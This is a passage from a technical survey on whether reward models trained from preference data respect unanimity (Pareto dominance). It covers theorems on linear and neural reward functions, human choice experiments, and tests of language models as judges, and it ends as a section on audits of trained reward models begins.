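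### Voters as directions

Ge and colleagues proved the main negative results in a setting they call linear social choice. Each response is a list of d numbers, its feature vector x, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d

Training adjusts only the weights θ. This matches a reward model whose developer freezes a language model and trains a single layer on its internal representation of each response (the embedding). Developers often train the rest of the network too, so the setting is a simplification.

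Each voter also has a vector of weights, v, and ranks all the responses by their weighted sums. Doubling the weights would not change the ranking, so only the direction of v matters.

A linear reward can't produce every ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, because the middle response can never come first or last. This limit doesn't explain the failures below, because a Pareto-optimal linear reward always exists. Each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward, and that reward agrees with her on every pair, including those on which all voters agree. The question is whether minimising the loss finds a Pareto-optimal reward.

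Hollender and Kraiczy apply the same mathematics to attributes by treating written principles as voters. They follow Anthropic's practice of having annotators judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its later method, Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the comparisons. "More helpful" is then one direction in the embedding and "less toxic" is another. They base this on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a language model's embedding. They also argue that linearity is more realistic for a principle than for a person, which seems right, since a person's preferences mix many considerations that can interact.

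### How minimising the loss can break unanimity

In this setting, training picks the θ that minimises a sum over all voters and all pairs. Each term is ℓ(t), where t is the reward of the response the voter rejected minus the reward of the one she preferred. For the Bradley-Terry loss, ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). Ge and colleagues proved that every rule of this kind violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency for some set of responses and voters, provided that ℓ meets two conditions:

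- ℓ(t) is lower for some t than it is at t = 0, so that giving every response the same reward isn't automatically optimal.
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential losses all meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes complete rankings from every voter, which is far more information than developers have, so a shortage of data does not cause the failure.

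The proof starts with three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority of voters rank them a-b-c and the rest rank them c-b-a. Suppose the majority is two-thirds and the loss is Bradley-Terry. Because the two rankings are reverses of each other, the best reward puts b halfway between a and c. Since c scores 0, 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 2(θ₁ + θ₂), so θ₂ = 0 and the second feature gets no weight. The loss is lowest at about θ = (0.47, 0), which gives rewards of 0.94, 0.47 and 0.

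We now add a near-duplicate of each response. a′ and b′ are lower than a and b on the first feature by a tiny amount ε. c′ is at (−ε, δε), where δ is between 0 and 1, so it is slightly lower than c on the first feature and higher on the second by an even smaller amount. The majority ranks the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the minority ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because it cares a great deal about the second feature and the minority because it likes low values of the first.

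Adding the duplicates hardly changes the best θ if ε is small enough. Each original comparison now occurs four times in almost the same form, which multiplies the loss by four without moving its minimum. Each comparison between a response and its own duplicate adds roughly log 2, whatever the weights. So θ stays close to (0.47, 0), and c′ gets a reward of about −0.47ε, which is less than c's reward of 0. This ordering violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because a linear reward could have reproduced the majority's ranking.

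In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues reported that the proof contains an incorrect value of θ, which can be corrected without losing the theorem. Ge and colleagues incorrectly give the majority's weights as (1, 1). A voter with those weights would value c′ at −(1 − δ)ε and so rank it below c. The weights (1, 2/δ) produce the stated ranking, since c′ is then worth −ε + 2ε = ε.

The trouble isn't peculiar to adding up a loss over individual votes. If training counts only which response the majority prefers in each pair, it satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only this information can guarantee Pareto optimality for linear rewards. They also examine the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters. It satisfies Pareto optimality when every ranking is available, but not when the ranking has to come from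 a linear reward. (They do construct a more elaborate rule that satisfies both conditions.)

### One voter and a limited budget

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a one-voter example. Let her weights be v = (0.1, 1), and let the responses be a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). She values them at 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so she ranks them a, c, b. Suppose θ must have length 1, so training can choose only its direction. The Bradley-Terry loss for three directions is as follows.

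| Direction θ | Loss, a over b | Loss, a over c | Loss, c over b | Total | Preferred by the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.32 | b over c |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.49 | tie |
| (0.10, 0.995), the voter's own | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.98 | c over b |

The direction with the lowest loss is within half a degree of (1, 0). It gives c a reward of about −0.01 and b a reward of 0, so it ranks b above c, although the only voter prefers c. The voter's own direction ranks every pair correctly but has a much higher loss.

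This happens because b and c are so close together that their reward gap is tiny whatever θ is. The loss on that pair stays between 0.69 and 0.70, whereas the loss on a and b ranges from 0.31 to 1.31. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the fixed length of θ as a budget. Training uses it where it reduces the loss most, on pairs whose features differ a lot or whose differences point in a common direction. A pair that differs only slightly, in an unusual direction, has little influence on θ.

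Raising the limit on θ's length would solve the problem. With these numbers, the best θ ranks c above b once the limit exceeds about 7.5. With no limit, training could multiply the voter's weights by 1,000, which gives rewards of 100, 9 and 0 and a loss close to zero.

Ge and colleagues impose no limit on length, but disagreement among their voters has a similar effect. When two-thirds of voters prefer one response and a third prefer the other, the average loss on the pair is

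(2/3) log(1 + e^(−t)) + (1/3) log(1 + e^t)

where t is now the reward gap in the majority's favour. This is lowest, at 0.64, when t is log 2, or about 0.69. At t = 10 it is 3.33, because the minority's votes become very costly. On a unanimous pair, by contrast, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Large weights would therefore help with unanimous pairs but are too expensive on disputed ones. If the disputed pairs differ in enough directions to span the feature space, as they do in the six-response example, θ can't grow in any direction without raising the loss on some of them.

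### More flexible reward functions

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that replacing a linear reward function with a more flexible polynomial does not guarantee respect for unanimity. For any fixed degree, the best polynomial reward can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even with two features and three voters. The result holds for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

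The simplest case of the construction, for a linear reward, needs only four responses. Here x is helpfulness and y is freedom from toxicity, both measured from an arbitrary zero. Two of the three voters rank the responses by x, and the third ranks them by y.

| Response | x | y | Best linear reward, −x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | δ | δ | −2δ |
| c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.52 |
| c₃ | 1.88 | −2.76 | 0.88 |

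All three voters prefer c₀ to c₁, because it is slightly more helpful and slightly less toxic, but they disagree about every other pair. If δ is tiny, c₀ and c₁ get almost the same reward. The Bradley-Terry loss for a two-to-one split is then lowest when the rewards of c₁, c₂ and c₃ are about 0, 0.52 and 0.88. The only linear reward that produces these values is −x − y, which falls as a response becomes more helpful or less toxic, so it ranks c₁ above c₀.

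This happens because the loss depends on the size of reward gaps as well as their order. A reward proportional to x would reproduce the majority's ranking and get c₀ right, but it would make the gap between c₁ and c₂ about four times the gap between c₂ and c₃, while the votes imply gaps of 0.52 and 0.36. Training therefore produces a perverse pair of weights, which fits the gaps better.

The improvement in fit is very small. If δ is negligible, the best linear reward that doesn't rank c₁ above c₀ has a loss of 3.216 on the five disputed pairs, compared with 3.210 for −x − y. Real training is unlikely to distinguish reliably between two solutions this close. So the theorem is a reason not to expect dominance automatically, but it doesn't show that training would end at the violating solution.

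For higher degrees, Hollender and Kraiczy use more responses, placed so that −x − y is the only polynomial of the permitted degree that achieves the best rewards. For degree d, the construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

They also prove a result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every width of two or more, there is a limit on the size of the network's parameters such that the best network within that limit can violate Pareto optimality. Such a network divides the feature space into regions and is linear within each. The proof places so many responses in the space that at least three from each group must share a region, which determines the function there. It uses 27 responses for width 2 and about 1.5 million for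 width 100.

Each of these proofs fixes the size of the reward function first, then chooses responses that exceed what it can fit. A modern reward model has billions of parameters and may have far fewer comparisons to fit, so it is not constrained in the way that a width-2 network is by 27 responses chosen to be difficult. But it still shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, and the proofs show that such sharing can be enough to break unanimity.

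### When training does respect unanimity

At the other extreme from a linear reward, training could adjust each response's reward independently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that training with the Bradley-Terry loss would then rank the responses to a single prompt by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to another randomly drawn one. The result assumes that the loss uses the true share of annotators who prefer each response to each other one, that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards.

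The proof takes one step. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, and this gives

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Pareto optimality follows if each annotator's preferences form a ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to that response. A therefore beats every third response at least as often as B does, and it always beats B, so A has the higher Borda score.

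Training doesn't guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so the reward should rank them A-B-C. But A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C. If the three responses are equally common in the data, B has the highest Borda score and gets the highest reward.

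The assumption about how pairs are drawn matters too. Suppose 80% of annotators rank four responses C-A-B-D, 10% rank them D-C-A-B and 10% rank them A-B-D-C. All of them prefer A to B. But suppose the data contain only three kinds of comparison:

- A with C, where C wins 90% of the time.
- C with D, where C wins 80% of the time.
- B with D, where B wins 90% of the time.

Rewards of −2.20 for A, 0.81 for B, 0 for C and −1.39 for D fit all three percentages exactly, so they minimise the loss. B's reward is about 3 points higher than A's, even though nobody prefers B to A. If every pair were compared equally often, A would get a higher reward than B.

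Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, study another special case, in which exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses and training can again adjust each reward freely. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and also Condorcet consistency, meaning that a response that beats every other one by majority gets the highest reward. Because each pair has one label, a response's share of the votes in a pair is always 0 or 1, so its Borda score depends only on how many comparisons it wins. If the labels form a ranking, the Borda scores follow it, since the top response wins all its comparisons, the next loses only one, and so on.

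Xiao and colleagues offer this to explain why training on human feedback works well despite the negative theorems. The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, a randomly chosen annotator still picks B 40% of the time, and the theorem then requires the reward to follow that label. The theorem therefore guarantees that the reward agrees with the labels when they are consistent with one another, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward agrees with the population.

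Pareto optimality fails in this case. If the labels rank A above B, B above C and C above A, the three responses get equal rewards, even though every available label on A and B ranks A higher. This violation is much less worrying than Ge and colleagues' example, because no reward can satisfy all three labels and a single label doesn't establish a consensus. Xiao and colleagues also show that with complete rankings from several annotators, replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice restores both conditions. The same change doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality for linear rewards, so the difference must come from restricting the reward function.

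### Separating representation from disagreement

Real reward models fall between these extremes. They first compute an embedding of the response and then turn it into a reward, and two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the loss due to the embedding from the rest. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response in a pair, and let q be the average of p over all pairs that have the same two embeddings. The excess loss is how far the model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of p, and it splits exactly into two terms:

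excess loss = average KL(p ‖ q) + average KL(q ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B)))

Here the KL divergence compares two probabilities of choosing A. The first term, which Dong and colleagues call the embedding loss, measures what the model loses by treating different pairs as identical. The second term, the agreement cost, measures how far the reward is from fitting the preferences that the embedding preserves.

Their example is the three-way majority cycle from the first section, with a two-thirds majority on each pair. An embedding that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss. But no reward can fit the cycle, because the three reward differences around it must add up to zero, and matching the votes would require each to be log 2. The best reward is a three-way tie, which gives a loss of about 0.057 per pair, all of it agreement cost. A coarser embedding that merges two of the responses hides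 the cycle by making every value of q one-half. The agreement cost is then zero, but the embedding loss is about 0.057 per pair, so the total is unchanged.

Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for the embedding loss, which falls as the embedding gets finer, and the agreement cost, which rises. They also estimated both terms on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, and found the same pattern as they added dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that the richest embedding may not be the best one.

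If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, any reward that is possible with the coarse embedding is also possible with the fine one. So if the layer that turns the embedding into a reward is unrestricted, the lowest achievable loss on the same preferences can't rise as the embedding gets finer. If the loss is lowest at an intermediate size, the cause must be something else, such as an imperfect fit or a restriction on the reward.

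The split is still useful for analyzing dominance. If everyone prefers A to B but the embedding merges them, they get the same reward. This violates Pareto optimality, and only a finer embedding can fix it. The cycle has a positive agreement cost but no unanimous pair, so a high agreement cost is not evidence of a dominance violation. The agreement cost also includes any error caused by the form of the reward function. In Ge and colleagues' example, all six responses have different features, so the embedding loss is zero and the violation comes entirely from the linear layer.

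### From constructed examples to trained models

Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical. They prove that for some responses and voters, the reward that minimises the loss violates Pareto optimality, but they don't establish how often such cases occur. The theorems also apply only to the exact minimum of the loss, which training a large network may not reach. They therefore don't imply any particular violation rate for a large trained reward model.

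In most of the constructed violations, the two responses are also almost identical and their rewards differ very little. Such a small gap has little effect on a policy unless the KL penalty is very weak, although best-of-n sampling can still pick the wrong response if both are among the samples. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is rare but think the condition is worth studying because violating it means disregarding the strongest agreement that voters can express.

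Near-duplicates are common, however. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, with many small variations in wording. Some small variations matter a great deal. For instance, two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have very similar embeddings. This resembles the six-response example, in which most voters care strongly about a feature that separates c from c′ only slightly. Whether trained reward models give too little weight to such features is an empirical question.

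Nasipuri and colleagues measured a reward model that closely matches the theory. They used a public dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four machine-written statements on a topic. In each trial they sampled 500 topics, embedded the 2,000 statements in 768 dimensions, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. The fitted reward reversed the majority's preference on 2.2% of the pairs where all five people agreed and 22.7% of the pairs with a non-unanimous majority. About a quarter of the pairs they checked were unanimous, compared with the 6% that independent coin flips would produce.

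The linear form accounted for at most a fifth of these violations, since a different way of fitting a linear reward to the same embeddings reversed only 0.4% of the unanimous pairs. These figures come from a single layer fitted on a frozen, fairly small embedding, and the data used to fit it included the unanimous pairs. A reward model trained end to end could do better because it can reshape its embedding, but it could also do worse on responses unlike its training data.

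## Experiments on the people and language models that supply preferences

The proofs in the previous section assume that voters rank responses without error, so any violation of dominance comes from training. Real labels can also violate dominance. If annotators usually prefer a dominated response to the one that dominates it, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will violate dominance too.

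*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes three ways of using a language model as a judge: pointwise (one response at a time), pairwise (two at a time) and listwise (several at once). People can label responses in the same ways, and they sometimes judge an option quite differently when they see it alone than when they see it beside others.

### Judging one option at a time

In *Less Is Better* (1998), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a set of dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces. He also asked about two servings of ice cream. Some people saw both options and others saw only one.

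| | Average price, seen alone | Average price, seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pieces, all intact | $33 | $30 |
| The same 24 pieces plus 16 more, 9 of them broken | $23 | $32 |
| 7 ounces of ice cream, overfilling a 5-ounce cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |

A buyer can throw away the broken saucers, so the larger set dominates the smaller one. But when each person saw only one set, people offered about $9 less for the larger set. Hsee called this the less-is-better effect. John List (2002) found the same effect with real money at a sports-card show, where people bid more for ten good baseball cards than for the same ten plus three in poor condition.

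Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a reference point. Few shoppers know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but everyone knows that a broken saucer is bad, so shoppers who see only one set judge it by whether pieces are broken. Those who see both sets can also tell that 31 intact pieces is more than 24. Averaging would produce the same pattern, since the extra pieces lower the average quality of the set. In a side-by-side comparison, the 24 shared pieces cancel out, and the shopper only has to decide whether seven more intact pieces are worth having.

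The less-is-better effect is a reason to prefer pairwise labels to single ratings. An annotator who rates one answer at a time may mark down a long answer for one weak paragraph, then give a higher rating to a shorter answer that lacks that paragraph and several useful ones. An annotator who sees both answers is more likely to notice what the shorter one leaves out. However, a reward model trained on pairwise labels still scores each answer alone. It learns to avoid the effect only if its training pairs include enough cases that expose it, or if it generalises from other pairs.

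Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in *Distinction Bias* (2004) that comparing options side by side makes people exaggerate small differences they would hardly notice in use. A chatbot's user normally reads only one answer, so annotators who compare two may give too much weight to a slight difference in length. This is a problem for trade-offs but not for dominance, where the size of an advantage doesn't matter.

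### When people see both options and still choose the dominated one

People can miss dominance even when they compare options side by side. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

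People who commit the fallacy when betting violate dominance. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red, although they could have bet on red-green-red-red-red. The shorter sequence is the longer one without its first roll, so it wins whenever the longer one does. The students probably chose the longer sequence because it has more green and so looks more typical of the die.

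Rewording the question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for the second group. When the question was how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made the error, perhaps because it is easier to picture one group of men inside another.

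*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) reports an experiment that hid dominance by changing only the description of two gambles. A marble drawn from a box decided the payment.

| | Colors kept apart | Colors merged |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 90% nothing, 6% win $45, 1% win $30, 1% lose $15, 2% lose $15 | 90% nothing, 6% win $45, 1% win $30, 3% lose $15 |
| Gamble B | 90% nothing, 6% win $45, 1% win $45, 1% lose $10, 2% lose $15 | 90% nothing, 7% win $45, 1% lose $10, 2% lose $15 |

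In the left column, B pays at least as much as A in every position, and everyone chose B. In the right column, each gamble has the same chance of every payment as before, but in the third position A now wins $30 and B loses $10. In this version, 58% chose A.

Side-by-side judgment helps when the corresponding parts of two answers are easy to match, as in two medical answers that are identical except for the dose. Matching is harder when two long answers make the same points in a different order, and an annotator may fail to notice that one contains everything in the other.

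### How often people choose a dominated option

These experiments use problems designed to produce errors, so we can't use them to estimate how often annotators make errors. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) gives a better indication because it uses a wide range of problems, most of which involve trade-offs. In one experiment, participants chose phone plans for a fictional customer and earned more for choosing the cheaper plan. Each plan had two to four kinds of fee. Other participants chose between delayed payments. The paper also analyzes existing data on over a million choices between lotteries.

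Their theory is that a comparison is easy if it needs little trading off. Suppose we add up one option's advantages over another, attribute by attribute, and call the total P. We call the total of its disadvantages N. The theory says that people are more likely to choose the better option when this ratio is higher:

(P − N) / (P + N)

When one option dominates the other, N is zero and the ratio is 1, its maximum. Participants choosing between phone plans contradicted their earlier choice about 5% of the time when one plan dominated or nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest.

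In their appendix, Shubatt and Yang report "dominance violations" of 15.62% for phone plans, 13.95% for delayed payments and 7.66% for lotteries. They paired every problem in which one option dominated with every problem in which neither did, and counted a violation if the dominating option's share of choices was lower than the more popular option's share in the other problem. The percentages are therefore shares of pairs, not of people who chose a dominated option. For example, a pair counts as a violation if 35 of 37 people choose the dominating plan in one problem and 36 of 37 choose the more popular plan in the other.

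Differences this small often arise by chance. After correcting for the number of tests, Shubatt and Yang found no significant violations for phone plans or delayed payments. For lotteries, 10% of the problems with a dominating option had at least one significant violation. In some lottery problems, people also chose the dominating option unusually rarely, which fits the marble experiment.

The appendix gives actual error rates for a smaller set of phone-plan problems. Participants chose the worse plan 4.53% of the time in 12 problems with a dominating plan, and 12.28% of the time in 13 problems with a trade-off. Each dominating plan was cheaper on one fee and identical on the rest, so these were about the easiest comparisons possible. Participants still made errors on them, although they had passed a comprehension check and could earn money for being right.

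A reward model can still satisfy dominance when fit to choices with a 4.53% error rate. If it fits these choices exactly, the better option's Bradley-Terry reward is higher by log(0.9547/0.0453), or about 3.0. The errors limit this gap but don't reverse it. They matter more when each pair has a single label, because about one label in 22 is then wrong and no other label on that pair corrects it.

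### What difficult comparisons do to the reward

Shubatt and Yang's theory also conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing the better response depends only on the difference in reward. In their theory, it also depends on how much trading off the comparison requires. For example, suppose accuracy and clarity count equally, and response A has accuracy 6 and clarity 5, B has 5 and 5, and C has 8 and 1, for totals of 11, 10 and 9. Suppose also that the chance of choosing the better response rises linearly from 50% at a ratio of 0 to 95% at a ratio of 1.

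| Comparison | Advantages | Disadvantages | Ratio | Better response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| A with C | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 65% |
| B with C | 4 | 3 | 0.14 | 56% |

If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 1.52 for A, 0.26 for C and 0 for B. C gets a higher reward than B, although B is better and most annotators choose it over C. This happens because annotators easily see that B is worse than A, while C's flaws are harder to weigh.

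Errors of this kind distort trade-offs but don't reverse the order of a dominating response and the one it dominates. If A dominates B, then compared with any third response, A has at least B's advantages and at most B's disadvantages. A therefore has the higher Borda score, and under the conditions in the previous section (including training that can adjust each reward independently) it also gets the higher reward.

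When people value options one at a time, the resulting order can also depend on the unit they use. Shubatt and Yang asked 151 people about pairs of lotteries such as a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75. In direct choices, most preferred the safer lottery. But when people stated the sure amount of money each lottery was worth to them, they gave the riskier ones higher values on average. When they instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be equally good, they gave the safer ones higher values. This is a further reason to be cautious about rating responses separately on a numerical scale.

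### Language models choosing between portfolios

Language models now supply many of the labels that people used to provide. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, and the model had to answer A or B. For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each answer from the model's output scores. For most tests of the five proprietary models, they estimated it by asking the same question many times.

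The paper calls one portfolio dominant if it has a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation than another. All twelve models gave the dominant portfolio the higher probability in every such test. The paper describes this as respecting stochastic dominance, but stochastic dominance is a different condition. Suppose returns are normally distributed, and one portfolio has a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 10%, while another has 9% and 30%. The second portfolio has a 15% chance of returning more than 40%, compared with about 0.1% for the first. The first therefore doesn't stochastically dominate the second, and an investor who likes risk could reasonably prefer the second.

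The table gives the scores for five of the models. A score of 1 is perfect in each column.

| Model | Dominance | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

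A model's preferences are transitive if, when it prefers portfolio A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The paper's text gives a range of 0.957 to 1.000 for transitivity scores, but its results put Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. The other eleven models are within the stated range.

In the "identical options" column, both labels described the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would give each label a probability of one-half. Several models chose the same label almost every time, and six of the seven open-weight models leaned toward the first option.

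Buchanan and Foster corrected for this bias in the dominance test by presenting each pair in both orders and combining the results. With or without this correction, a model could pass the test and still choose a dominated portfolio. For example, if being listed first raises a portfolio's log-odds of being chosen by 2 and being dominant raises them by 0.5, the model chooses the first portfolio 92% of the time when it is dominant and 82% of the time when it is dominated. The model still gets a perfect dominance score, because the correction removes the effect of order before scoring.

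They report that the bias appears only when portfolios are identical or nearly so, which is unlikely in most of their dominance tests. But a policy's responses to the same prompt are often near-duplicates, so developers who use a language model as a pairwise judge have good reason to show it each pair in both orders.

All twelve models were less reliable when a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, was added to the options. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, such an addition should not change the odds between the original two. The models' scores on this condition ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6, and a score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of about 17%.

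People violate this condition too. When they choose between two options, adding a third that is clearly worse than only one of them tends to make that one more popular, which marketers call the decoy effect. For reward models, the violation matters most when a judge ranks several responses at once, or when developers train on the judge's probabilities instead of its choices. A listwise judge might change how it compares two good answers because a third, poor answer is on the list. Buchanan and Foster say that the models' order of preference is fairly stable and that mainly the strength of preference varies. A pairwise label that records only the winner omits this strength.

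All twelve models answered without reasoning first. Models that reason may behave differently. Developers can also train the behaviour. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen attitude to risk, its score on identical options rose to about 0.99. Its score on irrelevant options rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for a nearly risk-neutral target but fell to 0.80 for a more risk-averse one.

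### Language models judging a person by two acts

The portfolio experiment provides little evidence about compositionality, because each option has just two attributes and no separable parts that can appear alone. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a case with clearer parts. They tested ten frontier language models, in four steps, to see whether a model's judgment of a person who has done two things follows from its judgment of each act alone.

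1. They collected 229 descriptions of acts, such as returning a lost wallet or accepting bribes as a judge. Each model repeatedly saw two people, each described by one act, and had to say which person was morally better. From about 1,700 such choices per model, they calculated an Elo rating for each act.
2. They sorted the acts by moral theme (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and by strength, from extreme wrong to extreme virtue. For each theme they picked one extreme wrong, one minor wrong, one minor virtue and one extreme virtue, which gave 20 acts.
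3. They formed every pair of these acts with different themes, which produced 160 profiles of people who had done two things.
4. Each model compared profiles 1,200 times, answering the same question as before. This gave each profile its own Elo rating, which they compared with the sum of the ratings of its two acts.

On average, the sum explained 73% of the variance in the profiles' ratings. This is weaker evidence for adding than it seems, because a judge who looks only at the worse of a person's two acts could produce nearly the same figure. If the four strengths are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2, the sum would explain 72% of the variance in that judge's ratings across all 16 combinations, since people with higher totals usually score higher on the worse act too. Conversely, even a model that added perfectly would fall short of 100%, because each profile's rating rests on only 15 comparisons.

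Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for profiles with similar sums but different combinations. People with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong had an average sum of 2,119, and people with two minor virtues had 2,120. If the models added the ratings, they should rate the two groups about equally. Instead, all ten models rated the group with an extreme virtue higher, by an average of 35 points (95% confidence interval 24.5 to 43). A 35-point lead corresponds to winning 55% of direct comparisons, so the effect is small.

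The result shows that the models don't simply add the ratings of single acts, but it doesn't rule out additivity in the sense of the first section, because they could be adding different values. For example, if the four strengths were worth −5, −1, 1 and 5, an extreme virtue with a minor wrong would total 4, above two minor virtues at 2. An extreme wrong with a minor virtue would total −4, below two minor wrongs at −2. Both orders match those the models gave.

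Zhang and colleagues checked whether a curve fitted to the sum could remove the effect, and the effect stayed at about 35 points. But the curve rescales only the total and can't change the value of one act relative to another. A direct test of separability would check whether replacing one act with another always changes the ranking in the same direction, whatever the person's other act is.

The experiment also can't distinguish adding from averaging. Every profile has two acts, so the average is always half the sum, and a judge who adds would choose the same person as a judge who averages in every comparison. To tell them apart, researchers would need profiles with different numbers of acts, such as one extreme virtue alone and the same virtue with a minor one. Only an averaging judge would rate the second person lower because of the minor virtue, which is the violation of dominance described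 in the first section.

Norman Anderson ran this kind of test on people in *Averaging versus Adding as a Stimulus-Combination Rule in Impression Formation* (1965). Participants liked a person described by two very favorable adjectives slightly more than one described by the same two and two mildly favorable ones, which contradicts the idea that people add up the adjectives' values. Simple averaging doesn't fit the results either, because participants liked a person with four very favorable adjectives more than one with two.

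Anderson's explanation was that people average the adjectives together with a neutral first impression. If that impression is worth 0 and counts as much as one adjective, two adjectives worth 10 each average to 20/3, or about 6.7. Adding two worth 4 each lowers the average to 5.6, while adding two more worth 10 each instead raises it to 8. A reward model trained on single ratings from people who judge this way could learn to penalise useful but unremarkable additions to a good answer.

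The models also agreed with one another more than people did. Zhang and colleagues gave 25 people ten of the comparisons. When the acts in one profile had a much higher total, people chose the same profile as the models 91% of the time. Five comparisons set a profile with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against one with two minor virtues. In these, people matched the models only 62% of the time, which isn't reliably different from an even split, while all ten models favored the same profile every time. Replacing human annotators with language models could therefore produce nearly unanimous labels on a question that divides people. Pareto optimality would then require the reward to follow a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

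### From gambles and moral profiles to written responses

None of these experiments asked anyone to judge a chatbot's answers, and most of them leave out the hardest part of that task, which is working out how good each answer is. The portfolio prompts state the return and risk as numbers, and the phone plans list every fee. An annotator comparing two medical answers has to find out which dose is correct before using dominance to choose between them. A language model's perfect score on stated returns and risks is therefore weak evidence that it would respect dominance when one answer is more accurate than the other. Human annotators probably choose dominated responses more than 4.5% of the time, the error rate for phone plans, at least when the answers are long or the subject is unfamiliar.

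Failures on simple tasks are more likely to carry over. If a model always chooses the same label when two portfolios are identical, its error is unrelated to finance, and it may well do the same with two answers that differ in a single number.

The moral profiles are also simpler than most responses because the two acts are unrelated. Sentences in an answer can contradict, repeat or depend on one another, as with the recipe that mixes grams and ounces. A sum of separate ratings probably predicts judgments of these profiles better than judgments of such answers.

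## Tests and audits of trained reward models

Nasipuri and colleagues measured Pareto optimality directly, but only for a single layer on a frozen embedding. For large reward models trained end to end, the evidence on dominance and compositionality is mostly indirect and needs some interpretation. Researchers have looked for particular biases, such as a preference for agreeing with the user, without checking whether the favoured response is dominated.

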